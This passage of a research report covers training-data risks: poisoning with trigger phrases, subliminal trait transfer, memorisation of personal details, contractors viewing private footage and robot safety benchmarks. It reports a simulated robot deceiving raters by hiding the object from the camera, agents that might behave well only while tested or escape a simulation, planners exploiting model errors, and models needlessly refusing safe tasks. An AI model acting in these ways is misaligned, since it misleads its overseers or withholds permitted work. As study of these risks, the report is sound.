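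Gibberish is mostly a nuisance, but Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned models to answer harmful requests after a trigger phrase. Success again depended mainly on the number of bad examples rather than their share of the data. Developers often collect fine-tuning data from outside contractors, and one dishonest contractor could supply a few hundred examples. In another test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a planted behaviour. These experiments don't show whether 250 documents would be enough to poison a frontier model.

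### Traits that no reader can see

A model can also pick up a trait from text that seems unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning in a 2025 paper. They told one model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that mentioned the trait and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. The student then named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, according to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026). Misaligned behaviour passed from teacher to student in the same way.

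Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary sentences, which are closer to the rephrased text that developers now use in pretraining. A teacher model that had been told to love a particular animal paraphrased 1,000 sentences about unrelated subjects, and a second model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Student models were then trained on the rest. When the teacher had been told to love dolphins, its students named dolphins 19 points more often than students whose teacher had no favourite. The increase for eagles was 11 points. The effect was small for wolves and elephants and not statistically clear for owls. When the teacher told to love dolphins paraphrased sentences that insulted dolphins, its student still named dolphins 18 points more often.

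If this happened widely, a developer could not make synthetic data safe by reading it. But *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect depended heavily on how the student was trained. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The effect disappeared when all the parameters were trained instead. It also weakened when the instruction at the start of the conversation changed. In one setting, a student named wolves in 50% of its answers with the instruction it had seen in training, and in 13% with no instruction. Before training, the figure was 9%.

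These results make it much less likely that a hidden trait would survive a frontier developer's full training process, but they don't remove the risk for companies that fine-tune models cheaply. Nief and colleagues also tested only small open models with harmless preferences. Gisler and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method isn't public, so it's unclear whether their results depend on LoRA.

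Hidden biases in training text can be detected, but not reliably. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) compared suspect text with clean text to identify the subject of a hidden bias. Their method scored 0.83 when they knew which model had written the text and 0.46 when they didn't, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A developer who buys synthetic text should therefore ask which model wrote it and test that model directly.

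### Personal details in a bought archive

People rather than models wrote most of the text in company archives like Spirit Airlines', so subliminal learning is a smaller concern there than memorisation. De-identification can miss personal details, which a model could then memorise.

Researchers have studied this with the emails of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001, because the emails became part of a public training set. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, prompted models trained on that set and searched the output for real email addresses and phone numbers from the emails. They recovered more from larger models, and more of the details that were repeated in the training text. An employee's phone number may appear in thousands of email signatures, so deleting signatures and quoted replies is an obvious first step.

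*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that how often a detail appeared in the training data was a poor guide to whether fine-tuned models memorised it. Details in document headers were among the most common, but models memorised them only when each training step changed the parameters about ten times as much. Developers therefore can't assume a detail is safe because it is rare.

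How much models memorise is also very uncertain. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of the sequences in their training data. If Spirit's messages hold about 30 billion tokens, or 300 million passages of 100 tokens, a model trained to predict them might memorise between 300,000 and 30 million passages. Many would be greetings or legal notices. At the low end, *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) found no more than 17 exact email addresses in any one language, but the model it tested had 560 million parameters, far fewer than frontier models have.

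Using the archive to build a simulated workplace should reduce the risk, because the agent reads the records during an exercise instead of learning to predict every line. But its answers will often include names and details from those records, and reinforcement learning makes well-rewarded answers more likely.

### Bad conduct that looks like normal work

An archive can also teach a model to behave badly even if a filter would catch none of its text. Suppose an airline's staff routinely told passengers by email that they weren't entitled to refunds that the airline's policy allowed. The emails would be polite and contain no banned words, so a classifier trained to find abuse or dangerous knowledge would not flag them. A model that imitated the staff would learn to wrongly refuse refunds too.

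The habit might also spread to other tasks. Nief and colleagues cite earlier work showing that fine-tuning on a narrow task can make a model misbehave much more broadly. The effect would probably be weaker with an archive, which would mix a few thousand wrongful refusals with years of honest work, while the earlier work used datasets built for the purpose.

A reward based on the written policy would catch the wrongful refusals by comparing each decision with what the passenger was owed. It would not catch misconduct that left no trace in the records, such as an inspection that mechanics skipped but recorded as done. To find such cases, the developer would need evidence from outside the ordinary workflow, such as lawsuits, regulators' findings or complaints that passengers later won. To protect employees, Spirit's revised agreement excludes safety and disciplinary records, which are some of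 the best evidence of which work not to copy.

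## What changes when the unchecked data comes from sensors?

V-JEPA 2 learned from roughly a million hours of video. If 500 people each worked 2,000 hours a year, they could watch that much in a year. At $20 an hour, this would cost $20 million, which a company like Meta could afford. The same 500 people would need about 750 years to read Llama 3's training text, so a developer has a better chance of checking all its video than all its text.

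People can't check every kind of sensor data by looking at it, though. A reviewer might notice a fight in a video, but wouldn't spot a problem in a robot's joint torques or in 40 million hours of recordings from strangers' watches.

### Harm that the picture doesn't show

Most developers would rather use a classifier than hire 500 people. With text, a program can first set aside documents that contain almost no words from a list of dangerous terms. Silent video has no words to match, so a model has to examine the pictures from the start. At one frame per second, a million hours of video is 3.6 billion frames. If the classifier wrongly flagged one frame in a thousand and a person took 10 seconds to check each, checking the false alarms would take five people a year.

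Missed harm is the bigger problem, because it often depends on facts the image doesn't show. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot told to pick up a chainsaw and cut the leg off a table. The instruction is reasonable for a robot demolishing a wooden structure, but not for a robot butler clearing the dining table.

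*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models recognise danger in text and in video. Its scenarios were based on American hospital reports, such as one about a three-year-old with his grandmother's pill in his mouth. The best models of the time identified the likely injury from more than 90% of the written descriptions. On short generated videos, accuracy was 40% lower for GPT-5 and 27% lower for Claude Opus 4.1. This is only a rough comparison because the videos showed different scenarios from the text. But video can be harder to interpret, since a viewer might mistake the pill for a sweet if no description identifies it.

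Newer models are probably better at this. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google's model for planning robot tasks found the moment of a key event in a video with 91.3% accuracy. Its example is the moment to stop pouring coffee, which is easier to recognise than whether an action is harmful.

### Strangers watching people's homes

Reviewing footage also means showing it to someone. In 2020, test versions of iRobot's Roomba J7 vacuum cleaner photographed the homes they were cleaning. iRobot sent images to Scale AI, which hired workers in several countries to label them. PetaPixel's *Robot Vacuum Took Photo of Woman on Toilet* (2022) reports, citing MIT Technology Review, that workers in Venezuela had posted at least 15 of the images in private groups on Facebook and Discord, including pictures of a child and of a woman on the toilet. MIT Technology Review's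 *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023) explains that the images came from employees and test users rather than ordinary customers, and that one of these testers called the leak a violation of trust.

A similar case in 2026 involved Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses, which were already on sale. Workers at Sama, a Nairobi company that labelled data for Meta, told two Swedish newspapers that they had reviewed footage from the glasses. The footage showed people having sex, undressing, using the toilet and handling bank details, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract*. Meta ended the contract within two months, saying Sama did not meet its standards, and Sama sent redundancy notices to 1,108 employees.

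Meta doesn't dispute that contractors look at some footage. In a statement quoted in PC Gamer's *'We see everything'*, it said that they sometimes review what people share with Meta AI, that it takes steps to filter this material, and that everything else stays on the user's device. If the workers' accounts are accurate, the filters missed a lot.

It is less clear what the wearers had agreed to. Fortune (2026) says the footage came from users who had opted into sharing data for AI training. Republic World's *Privacy Nightmare* (2026) reports that the glasses often contacted Meta's servers even after users had declined to share extra data, but a connection alone doesn't show that the glasses sent any video.

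Either way, only the wearer can change the settings. On 31 August lawyers extended an American class action to people who never owned the glasses but say a wearer recorded them, according to The News International's *Meta glasses lawsuit now covers people who never wore them* (2026). MediaPost's *Lawsuits Mount Over Meta's Smart Glasses* (2026) describes further suits by users. These are allegations. British and Kenyan regulators have opened their own inquiries.

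In both cases, people saw the footage because a company wanted labels. Self-supervised training needs no labels, so it could keep strangers from watching, but then nobody would notice the bathroom scene and remove it before training. A program on the device could blur faces and discard footage from bathrooms, but it would make mistakes too. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group NOYB, told the Swedish reporters that once a company has fed footage into its models, the user in practice loses control over how it is used.

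### Plans that are not in words

A person can read a language model's written plan before the model acts. A planner like V-JEPA 2's produces a list of arm movements and a predicted end state, which is unreadable because it consists of about 360,000 numbers.

Researchers have two main ways to interpret such numbers. They can turn the numbers back into a picture, as Dreamer 4's decoder does, or train a probe, a small classifier that predicts one property from them. Meta's researchers trained a probe to name movements from V-JEPA 2's output. These experiments show that people can recover a lot of the information in the numbers.

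They don't show that people could recover whatever makes a plan dangerous. A probe for broken glass needs labelled examples of broken glass and won't reveal that the robot is about to spill bleach. A decoded picture covers more, but it can't show a glass hidden behind the tray or how hard the gripper is squeezing. A probe may also reflect what the footage suggests rather than what the model predicts, as in the diamond example.

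Many new robots avoid part of this problem by planning in words. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) describes a design in which a general model such as GPT-6 Astra interprets the request, plans the steps, and calls separate skills to carry them out. Jindal and colleagues also trained models to write out their reasoning about a robot's limits before answering, and these models followed the limits better than any frontier model the team tested.

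But the written plan covers only the top layer. The skills are often vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements, and they may not do what the instruction says. *OGAM* (2026) reports a test of OpenVLA, an open model of this kind, on 87 computer-generated instructions. OpenVLA completed none of the 24 that were feasible. In 43 of the 87 attempts, it did or visibly tried a task from its training instead. For example, when an instruction mentioned a plate, it reached for the bowl, because it had learned to put a bowl on a plate. Thirteen attempts created hazards that nobody had asked for, such as a stove left on. Three other models also failed to follow any of the instructions.

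A robot's grasping skill can return success when the cup is still on the shelf, and someone reading the planner's instructions would see nothing wrong. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* therefore recommends checking the result of every step with the camera.

### What people do and what they may do

Footage shows how people behave, including when they take risks. Someone who slices carrots without the safety guard usually isn't hurt, so kitchen videos would contain few of the accidents the guard is meant to prevent. A model trained on those videos could learn to leave the guard off.

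Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind built the ASIMOV benchmark to test whether the models that control robots can judge what is safe and acceptable. They had a model add a hazard, such as a chainsaw or a small child, to ordinary pictures from robots and people wearing cameras, then write instructions that would be acceptable or unacceptable in that scene. They also drew on hospital injury reports. The full collection has nearly 3 million instructions, but people labelled only 1,140 examples.

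The researchers then had models write rules from the same material and gave these "constitutions" to the model under test. With the best rules, its verdicts matched people's 84.3% of the time, more often than with no rules or with human-written ones. The researchers don't recommend one constitution for every robot, because laws and customs differ.

The second version, which Jindal and colleagues released in September 2025, added limits specific to each robot. A prompt might say that the robot can lift 10 kg with one arm and 20 kg with two, then ask the model to point to everything in a picture that the robot can safely lift. Models broke the stated limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

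Google announced a third version, ASIMOV-Agentic, in July 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, says the benchmark tests whether a planning model refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when it is unsure. The announcement omits the scores and refers readers to a separate technical report. Hansen and Xu report Google's tests of its own model, ER 2. They say ER 2 beats its predecessor and other frontier models at following safety instructions and detecting nearby people, and that it stopped a humanoid robot when someone came close.

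The newest independent results come from a different benchmark. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,632 tasks based on generated scenes. A model had to identify the danger, choose the right kind of response (such as refusing, asking a question or continuing with precautions) and propose a workable next step. The table shows results for tasks that unfold over several frames.

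| Model | Fully correct decisions | Harmful requests accepted | Safe tasks not simply carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.5% | 0% | 42.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% | 1.3% | 26.3% |
| RoboBrain2.0-7B, built for robots | 9.6% | 83.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 7.6% | 78.5% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B after safety training | 24.6% | 0% | 71.9% |

The last two columns each rest on fewer than 100 tasks, so small differences mean little. The best models almost never accepted a harmful request. They had more trouble with everyday judgement, and Claude Opus 5.5 needlessly restricted or interrupted two fifths of the safe tasks. After safety training, the small Qwen model never simply went ahead with a harmful request, but it also became far too cautious. Too much caution can keep a robot from doing useful work that involves some hazard, such as cooking with a knife.

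All of these tests use questions in words, and the models were trained on a great deal of human writing about safety. The scores therefore don't show what a model would learn about acceptable behaviour from footage alone.

Recordings of people doing tasks also rarely show when to do nothing. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) found that robot models can start a task when the instruction is blank. One version of NVIDIA's GR00T completed the expected task in only 6.5% of these trials. That figure can understate how often the robot acted because it leaves out any other task it did, so the paper recommends counting those too. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) tested models that took over halfway through a prohibited task, such as putting a wine bottle on a rack. Several models that would not complete the task from the beginning finished it from the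 halfway point. The paper's remedy is to train the robot to hold its position, since letting go would drop the bottle.

### When planning finds the model's mistakes

A world model can also be wrong about what will happen, and a planner makes such errors more dangerous because it searches for the plan with the best predicted result. In the table-clearing example, a broken glass was as bad as 200 seconds of delay, and lifting each item separately scored −42. Suppose the world model was trained on few fast movements, so it wrongly predicts that sweeping everything into a tray at full speed takes five seconds and breaks nothing. The planner would choose the sweep because its predicted score is −5. If the real chance of breaking the glass is 60%, the sweep's true score is −125.

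A wider search makes this more likely. If one random plan in 1,000 is badly overrated, a planner that compares 10 plans will come across one about 1% of the time. V-JEPA 2's planner sampled 800 plans in its first round, which would raise the chance to 55%. It then sampled more plans close to the ones it rated highest, so an overrated plan could draw the search toward it.

Unlike in measurement tampering, the sensors here may be working perfectly while the model wrongly predicts that a glass will stay unbroken. The next camera frame would show the mistake, but the glass might already have broken by then. Decoding the plan into a picture wouldn't reveal the mistake earlier, because the picture would show the same unbroken glass the model predicted.

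The table example is hypothetical, but in the ETH Zurich experiment with simulated walking robots, a policy exploited its world model's errors in the same way. Nobody has measured how often this would happen in a home. A developer could train several world models and reject plans on which their predictions differ, but models trained on the same footage may make the same mistake.

### The case for leaving text out

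Training without human text could also make a model safer, because its training data would not include instructions for making weapons or the many stories, manuals and court cases that describe how people deceive one another.

The text-filtering experiments give some support to the claim about weapons, since a model trained on no text should know even less of the relevant biology than the filtered models did. But such a model could still learn some dangerous skills from footage, such as how to handle laboratory equipment, and it could find written instructions if it later learned to read.

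The claim about deceit rests on argument, and some evidence counts against it. The simulated robot that fooled its raters by putting its hand between an object and the camera had not been trained on any text about lying. A model trained without text would lack written descriptions of human weaknesses, but it could still learn to mislead people from the rewards it received.

Jacob Cannell (2022), in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, proposes a way to test for such behaviour before an agent reaches the real world. LOVE stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment", as *Blog post review* (2022) explains. Cannell wants developers to improve on the mechanisms behind human empathy and altruism, and to test the resulting agents repeatedly in a "simbox", a closed simulated world. Developers would control everything in it, so they could leave out weapons, computer science and any sign that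 it was a simulation. They could let an agent win power over the others and see how it treated them. An agent that had read the web would be much harder to test this way, because it might recognise the experiment and behave well until it was over.

The main difficulty is deciding how realistic to make the simulation. A simple world may not show how an agent would treat real people, while a detailed one would take more computing power and give the agent more chances to work out that it was in a simulation and perhaps escape. The simulation might not need to include every possible threat, only enough situations to show whether the agent cares about others. However, an agent could pass the test because its goals happened to fit the simulated world. No experiment has yet tested the proposal on a capable enough agent.

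Leaving text out of training would also remove some protection, if Byrnes is right that today's models behave well partly because they imitate human writing. The experiments with invented stories about well-behaved AIs partly support his view.

Developers are not building their main robot models this way. Parada describes ER 2 as a vision-language model that processes users' instructions and communicates with people. That lets people give it rules in plain language. Sermanet and colleagues recall that in 2009 roboticists said they couldn't build Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics into a machine because the laws were in English. Roboticists would face the same problem with a robot trained without text.
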